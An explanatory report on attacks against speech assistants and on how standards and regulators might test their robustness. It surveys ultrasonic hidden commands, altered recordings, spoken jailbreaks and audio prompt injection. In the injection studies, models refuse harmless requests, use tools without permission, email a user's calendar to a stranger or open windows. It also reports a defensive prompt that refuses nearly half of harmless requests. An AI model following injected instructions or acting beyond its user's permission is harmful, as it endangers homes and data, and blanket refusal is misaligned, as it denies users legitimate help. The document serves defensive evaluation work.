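# Standards and tests for the adversarial robustness of speech assistants, and the role of regulators

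## What is a speech assistant, and what does it mean for one to resist attack?

A speech assistant is an AI system that answers spoken requests or acts on them. The best-known are Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant, and similar systems run in cars and call centres. Early voice-controlled devices worked only with a small set of built-in commands. Today's assistants place orders, send messages, make phone calls and operate door locks, so people can gain by deceiving them. An attacker can try hidden or altered sound, a recorded or cloned voice, or spoken instructions that override the assistant's rules. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Measuring it or requiring it by law has to start with the path a request takes through the system.

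### From the microphone to the lock

Suppose someone says a smart speaker's wake word, the phrase that activates it, and then "unlock the front door". The microphone is always on, but most of the system is idle. A small program on the device compares incoming sound with the wake word and starts a more powerful model only when it finds a match, which saves computing power. *Training Intelligent Voice Assistant Wakeup with Controllable Synthetic Conversations* (Krzywicki and Wodnicki, 2026) proposes replacing the wake word with a small model that judges from the conversation whether to activate the assistant, so future assistants may not need a wake word. In the home assistants that Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil reviewed in *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (2020), the device processed only the wake word. It recorded whatever followed and sent the recording through the home router to the company's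 servers.

The next step, speech recognition, turns speech into text. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. The microphone converts the sound wave into a voltage, and a converter samples that voltage at a rate at least twice the highest frequency in the speech. Software filters the signal, finds where the speech begins and ends, and cuts it into short overlapping frames. For each frame, it computes a set of numbers describing which frequencies are present, and a trained model finds the words that best fit the sequence.

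Other software then decides what the text asks for. Older assistants matched it to one of a list of intents and passed the intent to a small app, which Amazon called a skill. Newer ones use a language model. In *Homebot* (2026), a home assistant design, spoken requests are handled the same way as typed messages from chat apps once speech recognition has finished, and the language model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, which are structured instructions to other software. *Talk to Me, Jarvis* (2026), a voice assistant for self-driving racing cars, restricts its model to mapping what the operator said to one of a set of predefined commands. An attacker who fools that model can trigger the wrong command, which could still be dangerous on a racetrack, but cannot trigger an action outside the set.

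The last steps in unlocking the door depend on the lock's maker. According to Amazon's current documentation, Alexa sends an "Unlock" directive to the maker's add-on, which operates the lock and reports whether it is locked, unlocked or jammed. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* adds that every such request carries an access token for the customer's account with the device maker. The token identifies the account but does not show who was speaking.

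### When the model takes the sound directly

Some assistants have no separate transcription step and instead use an audio language model, which takes sound directly as input. One example is *DESAMO* (2025), a prototype for older people's homes. After a trigger phrase, it records a short audio clip, and an encoder turns the clip into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content). From these, the language model produces a command such as ACOn(), which switches on the air conditioner. The speaker can ask for the air conditioner directly or just remark that it is getting hot.

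Losing the transcript makes an assistant's failures harder to diagnose. If a chained assistant opens the door when it should not, the tester can read the transcript to see whether the recogniser got the words wrong or the language model responded wrongly to the right ones. With an audio language model, the tester has only the input sound and the resulting action. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, recommends direct audio for natural, fast conversation and the chain for work that needs approvals, because the chain lets the developer store the transcript and run policy checks before the model answers. These checks cover only what the recogniser wrote, though, so they can miss an attack on the recogniser itself.

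Processing audio directly also gives attackers more ways to manipulate a model. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, describe the attack surface as expanding from the words of a prompt to the whole process from perception to reasoning. Accent, emotion and background sound can change how a model responds to the same request.

### Robustness, reliability and privacy

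Feng and colleagues also give a compact notation for attacks. An evaluator *E* applies a stated safety policy to the system's response to a request *x*, and returns 1 if the response is unsafe and 0 if it is not. An attack *A* changes *x* into *A(x)* to try to turn a 0 into a 1. Their *E* judges responses, but it extends easily to actions. For the lock, *E* would return 1 if the bolt turned for someone with no right to enter.

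Ordinary reliability is an average over the requests an assistant happens to receive. Robustness, in its strictest sense, requires *E* = 0 on every *A(x)* that the attacker can produce, so an assistant that fails against even one attack does not meet this standard. Because no tester can try every possible attack, testers report how many of the attacks they tried succeeded, and that figure depends on how good those attacks were.

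The usual measure of reliability for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system added, changed or dropped, divided by the number the person spoke. Background noise and unfamiliar accents raise it. A low rate is good for users but is little evidence of security. If a burglar shouts a command to open the door, accurate recognition helps the burglar get in. Reliability and robustness can overlap, however. A user's accent is a matter of reliability, but an attacker who tries one accent after another until a model's safeguards fail is testing its robustness. The sound might be identical in both cases, but the attacker chose it deliberately.

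Privacy is also separate from resistance to attack. An assistant could resist every attacker and still collect or share more than its owners would like. Edu and colleagues cite a case in which an Amazon Echo activated by accident, with no attacker involved, then recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of their contacts. The two subjects overlap only when an attacker is after private data.

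Robustness is also easy to confuse with a model's own ability to attack, which AI evaluators measure under similar headings. They might, for example, test whether a model can break into a simulated company network. In a robustness test the model is the target of the attack, and you can infer little about one ability from a test of the other.

### Who is attacking?

The claim that a speech assistant resists attack is meaningful only when someone specifies the attack. Security engineers do this with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources. Three cases show how much threat models for speech can differ.

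An attacker outside a house may need only a loud voice and a wake phrase that everyone knows. *Siri opens "smart" lock to let neighbor walk into a locked house* (Sophos News, 2016) describes a Missouri man who had connected a smart lock to Apple's home system and left an iPad in his living room as the hub. A neighbour who came over to borrow flour shouted "Hey Siri, unlock the front door" at the door, and it opened. The neighbour was a friend, but a burglar could have done the same. Apple recommended setting a passcode on the device. The owner removed the lock instead, reasonably objecting that typing in a code defeats the purpose of voice control.

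A television broadcast can reach speech assistants in many homes. Edu and colleagues mention a Burger King advertisement that prompted Google Home speakers to read out information about the Whopper from Wikipedia. Anyone who makes such a broadcast has to pay for airtime and find one sound that works on many devices, without hearing the replies or adjusting the volume for each room. The advertisement was little more than a nuisance, but a broadcast could also carry a more harmful command.

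A malicious user is allowed to talk to the assistant but wants it to do something its rules forbid, which makes the attack a jailbreak. The user can rephrase the request, speak in a different voice, put the request inside a story, and keep trying.

A defence against one of these attackers may do nothing against another. When Alexa gained the ability to unlock doors, Consumer Reports noted that the feature was off by default and that the user had to speak a PIN each time. Unlocking is still off by default, according to Amazon's current documentation. A PIN stops the neighbour who wants to borrow flour, but it is less effective against someone outside who has overheard the owner say it. It doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the attacker is then the user, who knows the PIN.

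Whether an assistant resists attack also depends on how much effort the attacker is able to make. Edu and colleagues report that in 2020 Alexa's optional four-digit PIN for purchases allowed two tries per order, with no limit on how many times someone could start the order again. Anyone willing to start 5,000 orders could try all 10,000 codes. Whether that counts as secure depends on whether the threat model includes a patient attacker. Feng and colleagues complain that research on audio jailbreaks has used different models, prompts, attack budgets and success criteria, so nobody can tell from the published results which attacks are practical. They want studies to report what an attack demands of the attacker, including the number of queries and how easily someone would notice it, along with its success. I think any test that a regulator relies on should report at least this much.

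### Why speech is a special case

Like many AI systems, speech assistants face attackers, but they have the extra problem that anyone within range can use their main input. An attacker has to get past a locked door, and usually a password, to use a keyboard, but can speak to an assistant through a window. By default, the home assistants in the 2020 review authenticated speakers only by the wake word, which users had to choose from a short list. One child used a speech assistant to place an order of about $300 on her mother's Amazon account.

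Li and colleagues point out that speech recognition is designed to even out the differences between speakers, while speaker identification (working out whose voice it is) is designed to bring them out. A good recogniser produces the same text whether the owner or a burglar speaks a command, so later stages of the assistant can't tell them apart unless the designer adds a separate check on the voice.

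*Cybersecurity requirements for smart home general purpose virtual assistants* (2026), a draft from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), distinguishes "local communication" from "strict local communication". The first requires the other party to be near the device, and the second requires them to be physically at it, as with a keypad. The draft's example of local communication is a short-range wireless link. A shouted command also fits that description, so designers who treat speech like keypad input will trust it too much.

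Sound can also reach many devices at once, which changes what counts as a low failure rate. An attack that works on one device in a thousand would be of little use to a burglar targeting one home, but if it were broadcast during a programme heard by a million devices, it would succeed about a thousand times.

People and machines also hear differently. Li and colleagues report that Siri woke up when someone nearby said "Are you serious?", which no person would mistake for an attempt to call the assistant. Attackers can exploit this difference. Edu and colleagues describe commands played at ultrasonic frequencies, which microphones pick up but people can't hear, and Feng and colleagues review changes to a recording that are too slight for a listener to notice. Someone sitting next to a smart speaker might therefore have no idea that it has received a command, whereas they would have a chance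 to object to one that was typed or shouted.

### Standards, tests, certificates and laws

International trade law distinguishes between mandatory product regulations, voluntary product standards, and the procedures for testing a product against either, as UNCTAD's *Technical Barriers to Trade*, a United Nations training text on the World Trade Organization's rules, explains. People who discuss how to make assistants safer often use "regulation", "standard" and "certificate" interchangeably.

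A standard is a document of technical requirements adopted by a recognised standards body. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), compliance with one "is not compulsory". The regulation names the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union as the international bodies. Countries have national bodies, and the EU recognises three European ones, including ETSI. The European Commission can ask these three to write a standard in support of a particular EU law, which makes the result a harmonised standard. The Commission sets the deadline and the content requirements, but only delegates of the national bodies may vote to adopt the text. ETSI's draft for home assistants is on its way to becoming a harmonised standard.

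A test protocol is the written procedure for a measurement. For the front door, it might specify the distance from loudspeaker to microphone, the volume, the number of attempts, and what counts as a success. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, defines testing as determining an object's characteristics "according to a procedure", so trying things out without a protocol is not, strictly, a test. Standards bodies often include test methods in their standards, but a laboratory, university group or company can also publish a protocol. Following the protocol produces a result, but someone else may have to decide what result is good enough.

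Conformity assessment is the demonstration that a product meets stated requirements. It can be done by the maker (first-party), by a buyer or someone else with a user's interest in the product (second-party), or by a body independent of both (third-party). ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as second parties, although some people may think of them as neutral. They also count an assessment as first-party if the maker hires and controls an outside consultant to do it, so a company that says external experts tested its assistant may be describing a first-party assessment.

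An independent body issues a certificate when it has decided that the product passed. If the maker issues the statement itself, it is called a declaration. An accreditation body, often with authority from a government, vouches for the certifier's competence and impartiality. Each certificate covers a stated scope, and the issuer can suspend or withdraw it if the product stops meeting the requirements. According to ISO/IEC, a certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

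A regulation is law. In the EU, the Parliament and the Council of member governments pass it, and public authorities enforce it whether or not a maker uses any standard. (In EU usage, "regulation" also has a narrower sense, a law that applies directly in every member state.) The law behind ETSI's draft is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements and takes full effect in December 2027. Strictly, vendors will have to meet the Act rather than the standards, though Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support Cyber Resilience Act* describes the drafts as standards that vendors will have to meet. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to satisfy the matching legal requirements. Most makers will probably want that presumption, so a good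 deal depends on which tests the standard requires.

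## How can a speech assistant be attacked, and how often do the attacks work?

Standards writers need to know which attacks are practical so that they can require the right tests. Researchers have attacked every stage between the microphone and the device that the assistant controls, such as a lock. They have sent microphones commands that people can't hear, altered recordings so that speech recognition produced the wrong words, got language models to break their rules, and planted instructions in sound that an assistant overhears. In the laboratory, many of these attacks succeed more than half the time. But most of the experiments fed sound files directly into a model, and few tested a commercial product.

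How often an attack works depends heavily on what the attacker knows and how the sound reaches the assistant. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internal parameters and can calculate which small change to the input will move the output toward the desired one. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only try inputs and observe the results. Attacks are harder over the air, where the sound is played aloud, than when an audio file is fed directly to the model, because echoes, background noise and the hardware can spoil a carefully made signal.

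### Commands that people can't hear

In 2016, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues hid voice commands in what people took for background noise. In 2017, DolphinAttack used ultrasound, which people can't hear. *Decoding Deception* (Aravindhan G, Govindarajulu and Shah, 2025) reports that DolphinAttack worked against Siri and Google Now.

Ultrasonic attacks exploit a flaw in microphones. Besides a voltage proportional to the sound that reaches it, a real microphone produces a small component proportional to the square of that sound. The attacker uses a spoken command x(t) to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency f, so the sound in the room is [1 + m·x(t)]·cos(2πft), where m sets how much the strength varies. Squaring this produces the term m·x(t), which is the original command at ordinary speech frequencies, plus some distortion. The command reaches those frequencies only inside the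 microphone, where nobody can hear it, and the recogniser processes it like any other request.

Early ultrasonic attacks needed special equipment, but a later one, NUIT, used ordinary loudspeakers. *SUAD* (2025) considers an attacker who hides a small device under a table and sends the ultrasound through the tabletop to a phone lying on it, using commands that imitate the owner's voice. These attacks carried short commands, and longer messages tended to arrive too distorted to use.

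Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, made the method work for messages long enough to jailbreak a language model. They measured how ordinary microphones distort sound between 17 and 22 kHz, around the upper limit of adult hearing, and shaped the signal in advance to compensate. They took 50 harmful requests and surrounded each with wording meant to prevent a refusal, part of which they optimised on an open model. A consumer loudspeaker then played each message to an iPhone 14 Pro a metre away. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies from 0 to 1, first for whether the model complied and then for how specific and convincing the harmful content was. These are the results for five models when the researchers optimised the wording on Llama 3.1 8B, so that the attack on each was black-box:

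| Model attacked | Input to the model | Non-refusal | Specific and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Air | Transcript | 0.92 | 0.885 |
| DeepSeek | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.745 |
| Grok-4 | Transcript | 0.78 | 0.733 |
| GLM-4-Voice | Sound | 0.98 | 0.813 |
| Qwen-Omni-Turbo | Sound | 0.58 | 0.503 |

Distance had little effect. Against Grok-4, the non-refusal score was 0.78 at one metre and 0.76 at four, a difference of one request in 50. The score fell to 0.70 when the loudspeaker was at right angles to the microphone, and to 0.68 with a different phone.

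To test whether people would notice the attack, the researchers played 32 adults two recordings of the same background, one of which contained the attack, and asked which of the two a third recording matched. In five backgrounds, average accuracy was between 47.5% and 52.5%, about what guessing would produce. But the youngest participant was 21, and children and teenagers can generally hear higher pitches than adults, so the attack may be easier to notice in a home with children or teenagers.

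The ultrasound delivered the message, but the jailbreak depended mostly on how the message was worded. When Ling and colleagues removed the structured wording, the score against Grok-4 fell from 0.78 to 0.178. The commercial models received text from Alibaba's transcription service, so the experiment doesn't show that a finished assistant, with its own wake word and audio processing, would have responded.

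It is also unclear what an outsider would gain by making someone else's assistant give its owner a harmful answer. Ling and colleagues treat the jailbreak as a demonstration that an attacker could send any instruction through the same channel. That is plausible, because transcription got only 2% to 4% of words wrong in their noise tests. A short command to a door lock should get through at least as easily, although they did not test one.

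Software could look for traces of ultrasound in the recording, but two of the three recording devices in the study filtered those frequencies out. The filter leaves the command in the recording because the command is at speech frequencies by then.

### Sound that the recogniser gets wrong

An attacker who knows a recogniser's parameters can alter its transcript of a recording by making many slight changes to the audio that a person barely notices, if at all. Carlini and David Wagner did this in 2018 to DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open recogniser. That year, CommanderSong hid commands in music. In 2020, Devil's Whisper attacked commercial devices without access to their internals, using attacks developed on substitute models.

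An attack's success depends heavily on how much the attacker changes the sound. Aravindhan G and colleagues altered recordings from a five-hour collection of read English and fed the files to several open recognisers. When the speech was about 3,000 times as powerful as the added noise, the word error rate of a small version of OpenAI's Whisper rose only from 5.60% to 5.66%. When the speech was about 30 times as powerful, the rate reached 64.80%. The paper's abstract calls changes at the quieter level "subtle yet impactful", but its averages for Whisper don't support that.

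Garbled transcripts are also of limited use to an attacker, such as a burglar, who needs the recogniser to produce one particular command. This is called a targeted attack, and it is harder than garbling a transcript. Aravindhan G and colleagues give examples, including a recording of someone asking Google to open YouTube, which a recogniser transcribed as a request to uninstall it.

Attacks are even harder when the sound has to be played in a room. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) observes that attacks that work over the air are typically audible to people, and that attacks that work only on files have limited practical value. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists physical attacks on speech recognition going back to 2015, including one that accounted for room echoes when designing the sound and another that sent commands through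 physical barriers.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) suggests that altered recordings can still disrupt speech recognition after being played through a loudspeaker. When the recordings were played to smartphones indoors, the recogniser's word error rate was 78.23%. The rate was 7.45% for unaltered recordings played in the same way, so the room and equipment did not cause the difference. The paper describes the test as an initial one, in which the phones faced the loudspeaker and the volume stayed the same. The high error rate also doesn't show that an attacker could choose which words the recogniser transcribes.

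Some attacks need no signal processing. Bispham (2020), in *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, hid commands to Google Assistant in strings of nonsense words, and commands to Alexa in sentences that seemed to be about something else. A listener might hear the words clearly without realising they contained a command.

### Spoken jailbreaks

A user attempting a jailbreak can speak openly and doesn't need to exploit the microphone. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly with text in mind, so a model that refuses a plain request may answer the same request in an unfamiliar form.

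Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, tested whether tone of voice can make an attack more likely to work. They put harmful requests inside stories, generated speech in five styles, such as authoritative and friendly, and sent the files to GPT-4o Realtime, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open model Qwen2.5-Omni. They used GPT-4o to judge the replies. GPT-4o Realtime gave harmful answers to 44% of 520 requests when the stories were sent as written text, 48% when they were spoken in a neutral synthetic voice and 58% when they were spoken in the most effective style.

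The paper's headline result is a 98.26% success rate on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which, according to the abstract, substantially exceeds text-only baselines. That figure comes from a different attack, AdvWave, in which a language model refines the request over 30 rounds before the attacker speaks it. AdvWave succeeded 89.61% of the time in an ordinary synthetic voice, so the vocal styles added less than nine percentage points.

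As in *Sirens' Whisper*, whether an attack worked depended mostly on its wording. When the researchers asked plainly for harmful content, tone of voice had almost no effect. GPT-4o Realtime complied with 1.0% of these requests in a neutral voice and 1.6% in an urgent one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 4.3% and 5.6%.

Yu and colleagues usually report the best result from the five styles. This is a fair measure of the threat, since an attacker can try all five, but it overstates what any one style adds. In one comparison they report a 57.9% success rate for the authoritative voice on GPT-4o Realtime, but their detailed results show 53.65% for that voice and 57.9% for a different style. They also tested 20 requests with human speakers. Against GPT-4o, the authoritative delivery succeeded on 11 requests, text on 10 and plain speech on 9. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

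Yu and colleagues found that the spoken attacks worked less often than text attacks on Qwen2.5-Omni, but the model refused in only 13.1% of the failed spoken attacks. In the others, it stopped too early, repeated itself endlessly or did both. This may be their most useful finding for test designers, because a low attack success rate can come from a model that handles speech badly. An update that fixes the fault could make the model easier to jailbreak.

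Some assistants, such as those in phone apps, accept typed text and sound together. Krishnan, Stańczak and Klakow (2026), in *On Optimizing Multimodal Jailbreaks for Spoken Language Models*, optimised both at once in a white-box attack on four open models, supplying the sound as files. The combined attack succeeded between 1.5 and 20 times as often as an attack on text or sound alone. Text attacks alone succeeded only 3.0% of the time against Gemma 3N, but the model became noticeably more vulnerable when the researchers added altered music. A laboratory that tests the two inputs separately could therefore pass a model that fails when an attacker combines them. This attack does not threaten a smart speaker that has no text input.

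### Instructions in overheard sound

An assistant that summarises a meeting or identifies a song has to process sound that its user did not make. An audio language model receives that sound along with the user's request, and cannot reliably distinguish content to process from instructions to follow. In prompt injection, the attacker exploits this by putting instructions in the content. The attacker doesn't need to speak to the assistant, and the user may not notice anything wrong.

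In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 open models by altering clips of speech, music and other sounds, usually 15 seconds long. They had access to the models' internals but did not know what the user would ask. To make a clip work whatever the request, they optimised it on 100 sample requests and tested it on 100 new ones. The clips made models refuse harmless requests, state falsehoods, pass on phishing links and use software tools without permission. Average success rates for different kinds of misbehaviour ranged from 79% to 96%.

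Three of the models could use tools, and the clips made them run web searches, download files and email the user's calendar to a stranger. The email attack had its lowest success rate, 59%, on Mistral's Voxtral Mini, because it often requested confirmation from the user before sending. This suggests that confirmation steps can help, at least when the user is paying attention.

The word "imperceptible" in the title is based on computed measures of sound quality, not on tests with human listeners. The researchers disguised their changes as the natural echo of a room and compared each altered clip with a version of the original that already had echo added. The measures therefore show that the clip resembles an echoing recording, but someone who knew the original might still notice that it sounded different.

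Chen, Wang and colleagues then sent clips to three commercial voice agents, one from Microsoft and two from Mistral. Clips meant to make Microsoft's agent refuse requests worked 98% of the time, but those meant to make Mistral's Voxtral Small pass on a phishing link worked 14% of the time. The success rate for unauthorised tool use was between 41% and 65%. The researchers had selected clips that already worked on open models from the same families, so an attacker starting from nothing would do worse. Still, when a company publishes a model's parameters, attackers can practise on that model before they try the commercial version.

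Warning the model about injected instructions barely reduced most kinds of misbehaviour, and asking it to check its own replies caught only 28% of attacks. A detector that monitored how much weight the model gave to the clip caught 93%, but this fell to 69% when the researchers adapted the attack to evade it.

All of these clips were files. *Piggybacking on Perception* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied a more physical attack, in which someone nearby plays an instruction while the user is talking to the assistant. The attacker knows nothing about the model's internals. The researchers created 2,160 clips using ten methods, including ultrasound, noise-like distortion and foreign languages, and tested 11 models with simulated tools. Gemini 3 Pro, then in preview, followed the planted instruction 69.10% of the time on average. The researchers caution that a real product might block an action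 the model attempted in the simulation.

The proposed defence separates overlapping voices and checks whether the instructions come from a consistent speaker. It detected up to 96% of attacks, but raised more false alarms when many people were talking. Those false alarms could be a nuisance in a busy kitchen, where people like to use speech assistants.

### Products on sale and real incidents

Early studies tested finished products more directly than recent ones. DolphinAttack targeted Siri and Google Now, and Bispham worked with Google Assistant and Alexa. Recent studies mostly access models through a programming interface, which leaves out the wake word, the microphone and any checks the product adds. Liu and colleagues, however, tried selected attacks on a commercial product, the Doubao AI Smartphone, with human volunteers. They report that the attacks worked and were hard to notice, but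 describe their physical experiments as evidence about individual cases, limited to the devices and places they tested.

The released version of Gemini has also proved vulnerable, though to text. *Invitation Is All You Need! (2025)* describes calendar invitations with instructions in their titles. After the user asked about upcoming meetings and then thanked the assistant, these instructions could make Gemini switch on the boiler, turn on the lights or open the windows. The paper rates the harm as minor because the owner can easily reverse it, but that rating seems too low for opening the windows, which could let in a burglar.

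*Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the security company SafeBreach found a similar weakness in how Gemini handled phone notifications. One version depended on speech. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞* that Gemini did not read links aloud, so an attacker could hide a question inside one. The user would hear something harmless, say "yes", and unknowingly approve the hidden request. SafeBreach told Google in August 2025, and Google reduced the risk that November by improving its content filters. A tester who examined only the assistant's audio input would have missed this flaw, because the attack arrived as text and relied on what the assistant left out of its spoken reply.

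Criminals have started to use prompt injection in text. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers. Well-documented cases of criminals using inaudible or altered sound are hard to find. The best-known incidents, the Burger King advertisement and the neighbour who shouted to Siri through a door, involved ordinary, audible speech.

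The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that people are safe. Ling and colleagues point out that spoken interactions typically leave no record for the user to see before the assistant acts, and Bispham notes that an attack is hard to trace if the victim did not hear it. An owner who found the door unlocked might well blame a faulty lock. But hidden-sound attacks may also be rare, mainly because criminals have easier methods. One email can reach thousands of people, whereas an ultrasonic attack needs a loudspeaker within a few metres of the target. Hidden sound could become more worthwhile to criminals as assistants gain control of more money and door locks.

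### How far the numbers can be trusted

Some of the success rates rest on very few requests. In *Sirens' Whisper*, Grok-4 complied with 39 out of 50, or 78%. Even if those requests had been chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 87%. Ling and colleagues instead used a curated selection from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests on subjects such as violence and misinformation. Yu and colleagues and Krishnan and colleagues also relied on AdvBench, so the jailbreak studies share its gaps. A model's score on AdvBench is a poor guide to whether an attacker could get it to unlock a door or make a payment.

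Automated judges make errors. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, attacked Qwen2-Audio with all 520 requests, and GPT-4o-mini judged that 76.7% of the attacks had succeeded. One of the researchers then labelled 120 of the replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had wrongly counted 9.5% of the harmless replies as successful attacks and missed 13.1% of the harmful ones. Correcting for both gives a success rate of (0.767 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095 − 0.131), or about 87%, so in this case the judge had made the model look safer than it was. The correction is uncertain because it depends on one person's labels and only 21 harmless replies. It also doesn't carry over to other experiments. When the researchers applied it to a weaker version of the same attack, the corrected success rate was below zero.

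The models also go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Google have released newer models since GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the old results can't show whether the replacements are more or less resistant. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name. Chen, Kim and colleagues could not obtain a fixed version of the model they used as a judge, so even their scoring may be impossible to repeat exactly.

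The obvious remedy is to run the old attacks on each new model, but researchers have good reasons not to publish everything needed to do so. Ling and colleagues released most of their code but withheld the part that generates the near-ultrasonic signal. That makes the attack harder for criminals to copy, but it also means that an independent laboratory testing a new smart speaker with it would have to rebuild that part or ask the researchers for it.

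## How can resistance to attack be measured?

Tests of resistance to attack usually measure the share of attacks that succeed and the share of harmless requests that the system refuses. Both are simple to calculate but easy to misread. An attack success rate of 5% could result from a secure assistant, a weak attack or an assistant that refuses almost everything.

Feng and colleagues give formulas for both. The tester applies an attack *A* to each of *n* harmful requests *x* and feeds the results to the model *M*. As before, the evaluator *E* returns 1 if the response is unsafe:

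attack success rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *E*(*A*(*x*), *M*(*A*(*x*)))

The tester also gives the system *m* harmless requests *b*, with no attack. *R* returns 1 if the system refuses:

benign refusal rate = (1/*m*) × Σ *R*(*b*, *M*(*b*))

In the first formula, *n* can count either recordings or requests, and the choice changes the result. In *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs*, Qian and Li (2026) used synthetic voices to speak 95 harmful requests to the open model Qwen2-Audio in six ways, including neutral, panicked and whispered, without changing the words. The model gave a harmful answer to 166 of the 570 recordings (29%), but 44 of the 95 requests (46%) drew a harmful answer in at least one delivery. With the neutral delivery alone, the rate was 4%.

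### Ten models, five attacks and two defences

Feng and colleagues ran the same attacks and defences on ten open audio language models. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the public collection JailbreakBench, turned them into synthetic speech and gave the models only the audio.

In three of the attacks, a language model rewrote the request before a synthetic voice spoke it. The model added instructions to override the rules, put the request inside a role-play, or buried it among harmless tasks. The other two attacks kept the request and made 20 versions of the audio. One varied the speaker's language, accent, emotion, age, sex and speed, and the other edited the recording, for example by changing its pitch or adding noise. These attacks counted as successful if any of the 20 versions worked.

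One defence was VoiceShield, a guard model that screens the audio before the main model receives it. The other was a defensive prompt, a written instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones normally. These are the averages across the ten models:

| Attack | No defence | Guard model | Defensive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 7.1% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Instructions to override the rules | 17.6% | 0.4% | 7.3% |
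| Role-play | 37.6% | 16.2% | 9.7% |
| Request buried among harmless tasks | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.3% |
| 20 ways of speaking | 45.8% | 44.1% | 9.8% |
| 20 edits of the recording | 22.3% | 18.9% | 2.2% |
| **Average of the six rows** | **24.5%** | **16.5%** | **6.4%** |
| **Harmless requests refused** | **17.1%** | **30.7%** | **46.1%** |

The averages include the plain requests. For the five attacks alone, they are 28.0%, 19.0% and 7.7%.

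If a regulator required an attack success rate below 10%, the defensive prompt would, on these figures, pass against every attack while refusing nearly half of the harmless requests. If the regulator also capped refusals of harmless requests at 20%, none of the three set-ups would pass. When a pass mark limits only attack success, an assistant that refuses everything gets a perfect score. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends that reports on defences include a table of joint outcomes.

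The pass mark should also apply to the most successful attack in the test, not the average one. The guard model stopped nearly all the override instructions but almost none of the 20 ways of speaking, and an attacker who knew this would choose one of those 20.

The results varied so much between models that a buyer may learn little about how a defence will work on one model from tests on another. With no defence, the five attacks succeeded 61% of the time on average against Mistral's Voxtral Small, which refused 1% of harmless requests. Against MOSS-Audio-4B they succeeded 6% of the time, but that model refused 56% of harmless requests. In some cases the defensive prompt made attacks more successful, raising the success rate of buried requests against Voxtral Small from 39% to 50%.

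With 100 requests per model, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate from about 5.5% to 17.4%, so any pass mark based on a test like this has to specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the top of that range. The benign refusal rate also depends on which harmless requests the tester chose. Some of these sounded suspicious, such as a request for a story whose main character uses heroin. An assistant that refuses 46% of the test's harmless requests would probably refuse a much smaller share of requests for the weather.

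### Tries and time

A low success rate per try gives little protection if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose an attack works 2% of the time and each try is independent of the others. An attacker who tries 50 times will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If the assistant locks after three failures, that probability falls to 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. A test that reports only the success rate per try would miss this difference, because the model is equally easy to fool in both cases.

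Real tries are rarely independent. In Qian and Li's experiment, at least one of the six deliveries succeeded on 46% of requests. If the deliveries had been independent, that figure would have been about 88%, but they mostly worked on the same requests. At the extreme, a model with no randomness will respond to the same file in the same way all 50 times. Testers therefore need to measure success after 10 or 50 tries directly, since estimates calculated from the single-try rate can be badly wrong.

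Resistance can also be measured by the time an attack takes. Feng and colleagues found that the role-play attack took 11.9 seconds per request, including the time to prepare the audio, and the attack using 20 ways of speaking took 74.8 seconds. The second attack succeeded more often, but the first produced more successes per minute. More than half of the 74.8 seconds went on preparation, which an attacker could do in advance. However, the researchers supplied the audio as files rather than playing it aloud. The recordings lasted about seven seconds each, so playing all 20 would take more than two minutes, and somebody in the house might notice.

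*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on 12 audio language models and found that success rates above 60% typically required at least 100 seconds per request, which the researchers call impractical in the real world. That is reasonable for an attacker shouting through a window, but a user trying to jailbreak a phone app can easily spare two minutes.

A defence may work mainly by making the attacker try more times. In the same study, an attack that makes random edits to a recording needed 58 tries on average to succeed against undefended models, and 118 when Microsoft's Azure content filter checked the replies. These averages cover only the requests on which the attack eventually succeeded. Doubling the number of tries helps if the assistant limits them or alerts its owner. Otherwise, it delays the attacker by a few minutes.

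### What a clean result proves

Suppose a laboratory makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate may still be above zero. To find how high it could plausibly be, look for the rate *p* at which 300 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

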